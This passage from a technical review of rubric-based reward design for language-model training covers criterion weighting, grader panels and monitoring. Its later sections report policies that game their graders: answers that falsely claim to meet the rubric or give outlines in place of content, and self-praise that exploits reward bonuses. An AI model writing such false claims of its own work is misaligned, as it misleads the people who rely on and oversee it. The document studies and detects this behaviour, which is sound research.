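The adjustment removes the extra influence that comes from the correlation, but presentation still counts as two criteria. Even if the two were almost identical, presentation would still account for two-thirds of the variance, so it matters more to remove redundant criteria first. In a rubric with only the two presentation criteria, the adjustment would change nothing, because two equally variable criteria get equal weights whatever their correlation.

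The formula also doesn't account for how important a criterion is. If 95% of responses meet one yes-or-no criterion and half meet another, unrelated one, the formula gives the first 2.3 times the weight of the second because its verdicts vary less.

Shen and colleagues tested the refined rubrics on two collections of response pairs with known preferences. With GPT-4o as the grader, accuracy on the 350 pairs from JudgeBench was 55.6% without a rubric, 70.0% with the refined rubrics and equal weights, 72.4% with weights chosen by a language model, and 73.3% with adjusted weights. Most of the gain therefore came from better criteria. Across two graders and both collections, the adjusted weights beat the weights chosen by the language model by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points. On JudgeBench, 0.9 points is about three pairs.

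A criterion has more influence if the grader spreads its scores more widely. Criteria can also differ in the gap between a criterion's average score for responses that met it and for those that did not. Making these gaps equal can make rankings less accurate. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured the gaps and used the true labels to equalize them. In one test with a Mistral 7B grader, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%.

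Noise is part of the reason. If good and bad responses differ by only one point on a criterion and the typical error is also one point, stretching the gap to four points also stretches the error to four. Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two responses. This gave better rankings than the other methods they compared.

### Rubric Response Theory

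A weighted sum gives the same credit for meeting a criterion regardless of the other verdicts. In September 2026 Yazdani and colleagues proposed Rubric Response Theory (RRT), which treats a rubric more like an exam. It estimates the overall quality that best explains the full pattern of verdicts and uses that estimate as the reward.

The chance that response $i$ meets criterion $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

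Here $z_i$ is the quality of the response and $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. As in the Rasch model, each criterion has a difficulty, here $b_j$, the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting it. RRT adds a discrimination $a_j$, which is how sharply that chance rises with quality. With verdicts $v_{ij}$ of 1 or 0, the reward is the value of $z$ that maximises

$$\sum_j \big[v_{ij}\ln P_{ij} + (1-v_{ij})\ln(1-P_{ij})\big] - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

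The last term keeps the estimate finite when a response meets every criterion or none. The constant $\sigma^2$ sets how strongly the term pulls estimates towards zero.

The invented example below has three criteria, with difficulties of −1 (easy), 0 (medium) and 1 (hard). All three have a discrimination of 1, and $\sigma^2$ is 1.

| Response | Easy | Medium | Hard | Equal-weight score | RRT reward | Advantage from RRT |
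|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.34 | +0.44 |
| B | yes | no | yes | 0.67 | 0.37 | +0.94 |
| C | no | yes | yes | 0.67 | 0.25 | −1.38 |

With equal weights, the three responses tie and the policy learns nothing from them. RRT ranks C last because failing an easy criterion is strong evidence of low quality. The differences in reward are small, but GRPO scales them up to full-sized advantages, so the difficulty estimates need to be accurate.

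A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and criterion text, and new verdicts update it at every training step. Its predictions are only moderately good, with a rank correlation between predicted and observed difficulties of 0.38 to 0.48.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of rubrics. On average, the untrained policy met 71.0% of the criteria, a policy trained on ordinary weighted points met 73.4%, and one trained with RRT met 75.1%. RRT's gain over weighted points was larger, at 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points, on most of the harder criteria in the medical and science sets. But the gain almost disappeared with two other policies (−0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B). Each result comes from a single training run. On two benchmarks outside the training data, RRT was ahead by 0.1 to 0.7 points.

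The stronger case for RRT may be that it requires less grading. It can estimate which criteria would be most informative about the current responses and send only those to the grader. A policy trained with half of the criteria scored within 0.1 points of one trained on weighted points from the full rubric.

RRT assumes local independence, meaning that verdicts on a response are statistically independent once the model accounts for the response's quality. Yazdani and colleagues found that estimated quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. The rest was concentrated in the similarly worded pairs mentioned earlier.

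This test can detect duplicated criteria, but a grader with severe halo error could pass it easily. If a general impression raises or lowers every verdict, the verdicts look the same as if they all reflected one real quality, so the model's estimate of quality includes the impression.

One of the paper's simulations points to this weakness. RRT produced advantages closer to the correct ones than a plain average did when errors affected only some of the criteria, but the plain average did slightly better when the simulated grader was more lenient towards longer responses. A preference for length resembles halo error because it can affect every criterion at once.

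### Shared quality or shared error?

Suppose a grader's verdicts on accuracy, completeness and clarity rise and fall together, while its safety verdicts are unrelated to them. RRT would tend to give safety a low discrimination, and so less influence, because the safety verdict reveals little about the quality behind the others. Correlation-adjusted weights would instead increase safety's influence. If the first three criteria correlate at 0.6 and all four are equally variable, each of the three gets about two-thirds of the weight of safety.

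The better method depends on whether the correlation among the three criteria is halo error or true halo. If the scores rise together because polished prose impresses the grader, RRT treats the polish as quality. If they rise together because some responses really are more accurate, complete and clear, the adjusted weights give too little credit for a real improvement.

To help distinguish the two, a developer can subtract trusted scores from the grader's scores and check whether the remaining errors correlate, which would suggest halo error. The theory behind the adjusted weights concerns correlated errors, but Shen and colleagues have no labels at this stage, so they estimate the correlations from the scores themselves.

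This check is practical mainly for a rubric that applies to many prompts, because twenty criteria have 190 correlations, too many to estimate from a few scored responses to one prompt. Without the check, a developer should at least prevent either method from reducing the weight of a criterion such as safety, whose importance does not depend on how well it predicts the other criteria.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

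A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. A policy that starts every answer with a neat bulleted summary, for example, may satisfy "well organised" on every prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make such shortcuts less reliable by leaving a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each training step:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j v_{ij}}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

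The value $m_j$ is 1 if the step keeps criterion $j$ and 0 if it drops it. At least three criteria always remain. Every response in a prompt group gets the same selection, since otherwise training would compare scores from different rubrics. The grader still judges the whole rubric in one call, so the method does not reduce the amount of grading.

Suppose response A leads its group by 5 points on one criterion, and response B leads its group by 1 point on each of five criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2.5 points, but A's is always either 0 or 5, while B's is usually between 1 and 4. Dropping criteria therefore adds much more noise to an advantage that depends on one criterion than to one spread over several. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of narrow shortcuts, though they present the idea only as an intuition.

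GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies on benchmarks they had not trained on. The table shows the average score late in training, from step 400 to step 600:

| Policy | Benchmark | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
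| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed the best score each policy reached, but it slowed the decline that followed without stopping it. On ResearchQA, the 8B policy lost 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. In a separate test on the medical rubrics, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

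Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If each of two copies has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one copy still rewards the same behaviour. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested dropping similar criteria as a block, which further improved the benchmark scores at every model size.

They compared dropout with POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary most within the group. On HealthBench-Hard, the POW3R policy scored 27.0, lower than with no change. Yazdani and colleagues had found POW3R better than ordinary weights, but their main test used the same datasets as training, so a gain on familiar rubrics may come partly from learning to satisfy those rubrics.

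Dropout also does little to reduce the effect of a general impression. On average it leaves the effective weights unchanged. If style influences the grader's score on every criterion, it still influences the scores on whichever criteria remain.

### Panels of graders

Several graders can each score the response, and code can average their scores or take a vote. This removes only the part of the error that differs between graders. If the errors of $n$ equally reliable graders correlate at $\rho$ on average, the panel is worth this many independent graders:

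$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.39$, nine graders are worth about 2.2, and no number of extra graders could raise the figure above $1/0.39$, or 2.6.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On three other tasks the best model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although a developer needs trusted labels to know which model is best. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

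*SynthAVE* (2026) found similar dependence in a panel of graders that labelled products. Errors correlated at 0.53 between graders from the same model family and at 0.34 between graders from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that stronger graders can share even more of their errors. Three leading models from different companies chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent graders would.

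| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading models | 0.44 | 1.9 |
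| Hossain and colleagues | The same 6 and 5 small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Mixing strong and weak models gave the most independent evidence, because their errors were almost unrelated. But the mixed panel of eleven was less accurate than the three leading models alone, judging 91.5% of pairs correctly compared with 93.3%.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* shows that different kinds of graders can make the same mistakes. The study tested three language models and Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven collections with graded scales. On these items, the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent of Jev's.

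The most confident errors are an extreme sample. The language models repeated 58% to 68% of all Jev's errors, depending on the collection, against an expected 27% to 54%. Some of the confident errors may be debatable. Where several people had rated the items, they were unanimous on only 10 of the 72 confident errors. Still, the median score of the three language models was never significantly more accurate than the best single grader, and on the learner essays it was 12.8 percentage points less accurate.

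Agreement among the AI graders on a panel is weak evidence that their scores are right. In all seven collections, the AI graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. In five of the six collections with several human raters, they also agreed with one another more closely than a human rater did with the average of the other human raters.

Several people may provide more independent evidence. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the same tasks. But the comparison favours people because the majority of 100 annotators defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct. Human raters can also share halo error, for example if they all admire fluent writing.

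When a panel of graders sets a reward, the main concern is whether its members share the same preferences. If every grader favours polished prose, the average will too, and more consistently than any single grader.

A developer who does use a panel should usually combine the scores simply. In Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, simple combinations had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons than a table with a separate estimate for each pattern of verdicts. Seven yes-or-no graders can produce 128 patterns, so a few hundred human labels leave many patterns with little or no data. The table did better in simulations where the pattern itself mattered and labels were plentiful.

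### Hard requirements

Neither averaging nor reweighting prevents a policy from making up for a serious omission with easy points. In the first example of a prompt group, response C did not tell the parents of a feverish two-month-old to see a doctor, yet it earned 0.5 for its explanation and plain language. A hard requirement can prevent this. Suppose any response without that advice gets a reward of at most zero:

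| Response | Advises seeing a doctor | Original reward | New reward | Original advantage | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1.13 | +1.27 |
| B | yes | 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.45 | +0.66 |
| C | no | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | −0.76 |
| D | no | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.59 | −1.17 |

Training now discourages response C instead of ignoring it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that an ordinary rubric reward can penalize an answer very little for omitting the most important advice. Deleting the key recommendation from a medical answer lowered the reward by 0.9 points, while merely naming an extra relevant item raised it by 7.3. Paraphrasing the answer changed the reward by about one point.

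The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding what the patient should do next. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Meeting one criterion therefore adds little to the expected score unless the response is likely to meet the others. For example, in a group of three, if the response has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of two criteria, meeting the third adds a quarter of the group's weight on average. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the response delays urgent care.

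With Qwen3-4B, training on an ordinary weighted sum raised the score on the detailed HealthBench criteria but halved the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on:

| Policy | Detailed criteria | Physicians' shared criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric did better on both measures than the weighted sum, but recovered less than half of the loss on the physicians' criteria. It still adds credit across groups, so a policy can neglect one group and make up the points in another. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that the weighted sum itself caused part of it.

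One criterion can depend on another even if the two are not equally essential. For example, a response with no citations should not get credit for having citations that support its claims. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents these dependencies as a graph and uses them to adjust the probability that each criterion is met before adding up the reward.

Hard requirements also increase the effect of grading errors. If a grader judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect response passes all the criteria in a group of five only 77% of the time, and in a group of ten only 60%. Early in training, every response to a prompt may fail the requirement and get the same reward, which leaves no learning signal. Hard requirements are therefore best kept to a few essential criteria that the grader judges accurately on an anchor set, or that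 code can check.

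## Watching for distortion while the policy trains

A grader can pass every test before training and still fail later, because the policy starts to write responses unlike those in the tests. Several teams have observed this by regrading the policy's responses with stronger models during training. Their runs are good evidence that grader errors harm the policy, but much weaker evidence about halo and order effects, because no published run appears to have varied either effect alone.

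### Weak and strong training graders

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B four times, twice on medical questions and twice on science questions. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards for one run and GPT-OSS-120B for the other. All other settings stayed the same.

A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it was more likely to wrongly credit a criterion than to wrongly reject one.

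Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions in its subject, and both the training grader and the panel scored the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at newly credited criteria, which the training grader accepted at this check but not at the previous one. They then calculated how much of this new credit the panel rejected:

$$\text{rejected share} = \frac{\sum_j w_j N_j J_j}{\sum_j w_j N_j}$$

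The sums run over every criterion of every test question. $N_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ is newly credited, $J_j$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and $w_j$ is its weight.

| Subject | Training grader | Share of new credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
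| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

These shares are probably too low, because a credit counts as correct if even one panel member approves it. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Their shares started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

A rising share of wrong credits does not prove that the policy is exploiting the grader more. Suppose that early in training the grader credits 160 new criteria, 60 of them (38%) wrongly. If the policy's improvement later slows and it meets only 30 new criteria, another 60 wrong credits would make up 67% of the new credits.

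The medical policy eventually stopped learning much of value, and its scores on HealthBench, an outside test, support this. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The policy was trained only once with each grader, so some of the difference may be luck.

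In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) also found that the choice of grader matters. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with five different graders, and the resulting policies' scores differed substantially.

### What the errors looked like

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations and described each mistake in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. The examples here are invented:

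| Type of mistake | Example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | The criterion asks for a drug and its dose, and the response names only the drug | 36.0% |
| Treats something unstated as stated | The criterion asks for a follow-up visit within a week, and the response only mentions "monitoring" | 34.6% |
| Accepts something loosely related | The criterion asks for a specific cause of anaemia in pregnancy, and the response discusses blood changes in general | 29.4% |

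GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both graders and hardly changed during training.

Any of the three types could come from halo error. A grader may accept a half-met requirement because it has a good impression of the response, or simply because it is careless. The classification can't distinguish these causes, because GPT-5.4 was told to identify which requirement the grader had failed to enforce, not why.

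A developer could look for halo by checking whether the grader's wrong credits cluster in the same responses. If a response wrongly credited on one criterion tends to be wrongly credited on several others, even compared with other responses of the same quality to the same prompt, the grader's general impression of the response is a likely cause.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

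Regrading with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten responses to each test question. They then calculated how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric in its prompt:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

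Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. $\Delta$, called the self-internalization gap, is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy becomes more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it.

Within each run, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training grader's score peaked at the last check or the one before it. A developer who relied on the training reward would have had no reason to stop the GPT-4o-mini runs.

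However, $\Delta$ measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, $\Delta$ kept improving until the end, although judges without the rubric came to prefer the untrained model. $\Delta$ also doesn't show which grading error is responsible when progress stops.

### Better scores and worse answers

For that medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The table shows how the ratings without the rubric changed on a scale from 1 to 7:

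| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics themselves are the likely explanation. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward a response for including something, and under 9% to criteria that require it to be correct or to leave something out. Even a grader that applied these rubrics perfectly would have encouraged long answers. The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

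The ratings may contain halo error too, because each judge rated all the qualities in one call. A judge that marked an answer down for padding might also have lowered its score for factual correctness. The number of false claims, counted separately, did rise during training, but so did the total number of claims.

The result depends on the subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports similar blind comparisons after training on a weighted sum of criteria, with two judges who did not see a rubric:

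| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers the untrained model | GPT-5.6 Luna prefers the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges almost always preferred the trained policy on writing tasks, but they disagreed almost completely on science tasks, so a developer shouldn't rely on a single judge for this check.

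### Policies that claim to have met the rubric

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a policy that learnt to praise its own answers. A larger model, given the rubric in its prompt and told to maximise the score, first wrote example answers. The policy learnt to imitate them, then trained on rewards from Qwen3-32B.

One science question asked for the derivation of a probability distribution in physics. The policy's answer claimed to present the derivation, to be at least 7,000 words long and to meet the rubric criteria, and it got full marks. Another policy's answer included actual formulas and got 0.648.

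By step 600, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of the policy's responses. Wang and colleagues had the same grader score the flagged responses again, with new instructions to ignore claims of correctness and to quote the text that met each criterion. Software then checked the quotations:

| Scoring of the same 4,096 responses | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.830 |
| Regrading with the new instructions | 0.422 |
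| After the check of the quotations | 0.404 |

Almost all of the drop came from the new instructions, so the grader could detect the missing content. It had missed it when it returned only a list of true-or-false verdicts.

The comparison policy learnt from the token probabilities that the larger model assigned to the policy's own responses, rather than by copying finished answers. Its score hardly changed under the new instructions, from 0.894 to 0.889, but the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, so this is a weak test of whether the instructions are too harsh on honest answers. The first policy's flagged responses lost about 0.57 points each, which is hard to explain by harshness alone.

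A second run used examples from a larger model instructed to write a complete answer, not to maximise the score. The policy still learned to write outlines as a shortcut. One response, to a question about why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting, included the instruction to "discuss the performance implications" and got full marks. By step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading cut the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

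### Halo, credulity or both?

A grader might give credit for false claims because it treats them as true (credulity) or because their confident tone improves its impression of the whole response (halo error). A blanket claim to have met the rubric raises every score in either case, so the runs by Wang and colleagues can't show which error occurred. The new grading instructions can't either, because asking for quotations makes both errors harder to make.

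A deletion test shows how little some verdicts depend on the required content. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 responses that had earned credit on a particular criterion during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each. One lacked everything that the criterion required, and the other lacked only general statements that did not help to meet it. The table shows how often the criterion kept its credit:

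| Training grader | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the required content should have brought these figures close to zero. Some responses may have lacked that content from the start, but the grader was wrong to credit those too. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with either grader, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

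The surviving credit could come from halo error, since the rest of the response could still make a good impression, or from the grader accepting the remaining general statements too readily. In one example, the rubric requires the response to ask where a patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ by region, and the grader accepts this, which looks more like loose reading than halo error.

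A developer can distinguish credulity from halo error by adding a false claim about one criterion, such as "the full calculation is shown above", to a response that lacks the calculation. If only the calculation score rises, the grader is credulous. If scores for unrelated criteria, such as safety, also rise, the grader shows halo error too. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead provides the control. The self-praising policy's scores most likely reflect both errors, but credulity alone could explain all the published results.

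### When most responses get high scores

Wrong credit can also remove the training signal. At step 600 of the self-praising policy's run, all eight responses got full marks in 41.2% of prompt groups, so the rubric scores in those groups had no differences for GRPO to learn from.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, tracked this loss of signal over a longer period. They trained one model both as the policy and as the writer of the rubrics. In the standard method, the model switches roles on a fixed schedule. Up to step 800, every response got the same reward on 27% to 32% of the 100 test prompts. At step 1,000, the share was 44%, though the size of the increase is uncertain with so few prompts.

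Their own method switches to rubric writing when too many groups have high, nearly equal rewards. With this method, the share of groups with identical rewards averaged 24.5% and did not rise. In 95.5% of these groups, every response scored at least 0.8, so identical rewards almost always meant that all the responses had scored well.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy had outgrown its rubrics. Real improvement would produce this pattern, but so would a lenient or easily fooled grader. The grader in these runs was a small model with 1.7 billion parameters that gave one score for the whole rubric. Regrading some of the high-scoring groups with a stronger model would show which explanation is right.

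It also helps to check whether the responses differ. Chen and colleagues measured the variety of wording and meaning in each group. Equal rewards are appropriate when the responses are nearly identical, but if the responses vary widely, the rubric or the grader is probably missing something.

### What the training runs have not isolated

The runs that come closest to testing halo or order also changed other things:

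| Study | What differed between runs | Why it does not isolate halo or order |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | The training grader | A stronger grader makes fewer errors of every kind |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Separate scores for each criterion, or one score for the whole list | The formula for the reward changed as well |
| Wang, Hao and colleagues | A bonus for one known feature | The bonus went to the total, not to particular criteria |

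Mahmoud and colleagues had the grader score the whole rubric in one call, so halo and order effects may have contributed to their results. In a side test on medical answers, grading each criterion in its own call changed agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 percentage points. That test measured accuracy on a fixed set of answers, so it can't show how either method would affect a policy during training.

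In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, using a single score for the whole list instead of adding up separate points recovered nearly 40% of the loss on the physicians' shared criteria. A single score might leave more room for a general impression. If it did, that impression was less harmful here than adding up points, but the experiment did not measure halo.

The bonus experiment is the best model for a proper test. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used an ordinary grader's score as the clean reward and added 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature. Because they knew the bonus exactly, they could see when the policy began to exploit it. They ran eight combinations of feature and dataset, and the policy exploited the bonus in six:

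| Training data | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

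The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful ones. Within each dataset, the policy exploited such features sooner.

On HealthBench, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for the policy trained without a bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model. In the earlier model of a criterion score, halo from a feature the rubric never mentions adds the same kind of bonus to the reward, so these runs suggest that such halo would do real harm.

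The six runs also suggest that a policy may exploit halo from polished prose early, if its good answers tend to be polished. But six is a small sample, and a bonus of 0.5 may be much larger than a real halo effect. None of the runs tested halo from one of the rubric's own criteria.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would start with the most accurate criterion scores available and use code to add one known error to them. Comparing scores from a single call covering all criteria with scores from a separate call for each criterion is less informative, because that choice can also change how harshly the grader scores and how much random noise the scores contain.

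The rubric could have the same four equally weighted criteria as the earlier halo example: accuracy, completeness, safety and style. The full experiment would have six conditions, with each response's lead or deficit in style measured from its prompt group's average:

| Condition | What the code does | Result that would show an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Leaves the scores alone | – |
| Halo | Adds half of each response's lead or deficit in style to its other scores | Style improves more than in the clean run, and accuracy less |
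| Shuffled halo | Adds the same amounts, but to randomly chosen responses in the group | Everything improves more slowly |
| Fixed order | Adds half of each score to the next one | The criteria at the start of the list improve most |
| Reversed order | Does the same with the list reversed | The criteria that used to be last improve most |
| Carry-over | Puts the responses in random order and subtracts a tenth of the previous response's score | Everything improves more slowly |

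The shuffled condition is needed to distinguish the effect of halo from that of random error. It adds errors as large as those in the halo condition but removes their link with style. If both policies end up equally bad, random error explains the damage. If only the halo policy favors style over accuracy, halo is the cause.

The responses need a strict length limit so that style and content compete for space. Otherwise the policy might improve both, and the grader's error would appear harmless. Different experts should score different qualities of the final responses, so that halo doesn't affect the results. The code should not cut off scores at the ends of the scale, because that would add a second error.

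Each condition needs at least three runs with different random seeds. Mahmoud and colleagues used 16 H100 processors for about a day and a half per run, so 18 similar runs would take about 10,400 processor-hours. A second round could vary the size of the halo error to find out how much a developer can tolerate.

### A monitoring routine

Until someone runs such an experiment, a developer has to look for each kind of distortion directly. The schedule below combines checks from the published runs with the tests for halo and order described earlier. Nobody has tested the combination as a whole.

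Later results mean little without a baseline recorded before training. This baseline should include the untrained model's answers to about 300 prompts that the policy will never train on, the scores for those answers, and the results of the edit and order tests.

**Every 20 to 25 steps**, the current policy answers the same prompts. The training grader scores the answers using the exact call that produces the reward. A stronger model from another family then scores them one criterion per call, and must provide a quotation for each credit that depends on content. Yang and colleagues regraded every 20 steps in their tests of rubric dropout, tracking the stronger grader's score, the gap between the two graders and the share of criteria that only the training grader accepted. A constant difference in severity between the graders does not matter here, because it does not make the gap grow.

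This check would add less than 5% to the number of grader calls at the rates in Plesner and colleagues' runs, although each call to the stronger model costs more.

Every 100 steps, the training grader should score about 100 current responses four times: twice in the usual criterion order as a baseline, once in reverse and once in a random order. If one call covers several responses, their order should be shuffled as well. Each check also needs a new set of controlled edits made from current responses, because the original set no longer resembles what the policy writes. Regrading the anchor set shows whether the grader itself has changed.

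Every 100 steps, it also helps to have a person read about 20 of the highest-scoring responses beside the answers to the same prompts from early in training. A new habit is easier to see in this comparison than in a single response. Wang, Hao and colleagues found the same with automatic monitors. An agent that compared early and late responses detected the start of exploitation in all six runs, while monitors that judged each step separately missed it in three.

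The correlations between criteria can rise without any halo error when the policy improves. Suppose accuracy and clarity scores are uncorrelated at step 100 and again at step 400, each with a standard deviation of 1 point at both steps. If both averages rise by 2 points between those steps, pooling the two sets of responses will produce a correlation of 0.5.

At each check, a developer should therefore subtract each prompt group's average from the scores, then calculate the correlations between criteria for that check alone. This requires several responses per prompt, which the training batches already contain. Even then, the policy may have learnt a better approach that it uses in only some responses. Those responses will be better on every criterion, so the scores can correlate without a halo effect.

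As in the earlier check for shared error, the most useful figure is the correlation between the training grader's errors (its scores minus the reference scores) on different criteria. Real improvement raises both the grader's scores and the reference scores without changing the errors, so a rising correlation probably means that halo error is growing. The reference scores for each criterion must come from a separate call or, preferably, a different person.

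The limits below are starting points that a developer should adjust after a trial run:

| Signal | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward rises while the reference score falls at three checks in a row | The policy is exploiting the grader | Stop |
| The panel rejects a share of new credit that is 10 points above its starting level at two checks in a row | Real progress is running out, or exploitation is growing | Pause and read the rejected cases |
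| More than 40% of groups have high, nearly equal rewards | The rubric is too easy or the grader too lenient | Pause and regrade some of those groups |
| Edits to one quality change unrelated scores more than they did before training | Halo error is growing | Pause and change the grading call |
| Reversing the criteria changes many more verdicts than repeating the call | Order affects the reward | Average two orders or use separate calls |
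| Judges without the rubric prefer the untrained model | The rubric omits something important | Stop and rewrite the rubric |

The scores may be distorted even when the gap between the two graders stays flat, because both may score polished prose too highly. The edits and the human reader are meant to catch this.

Disagreement between graders can also be useful during training. When updating the policy, Liu and colleagues excluded the responses their graders disagreed on most and gave more weight to confident graders. Together, these changes produced better policies than any single grader did, whereas a plain average of the graders did not beat the best single grader.

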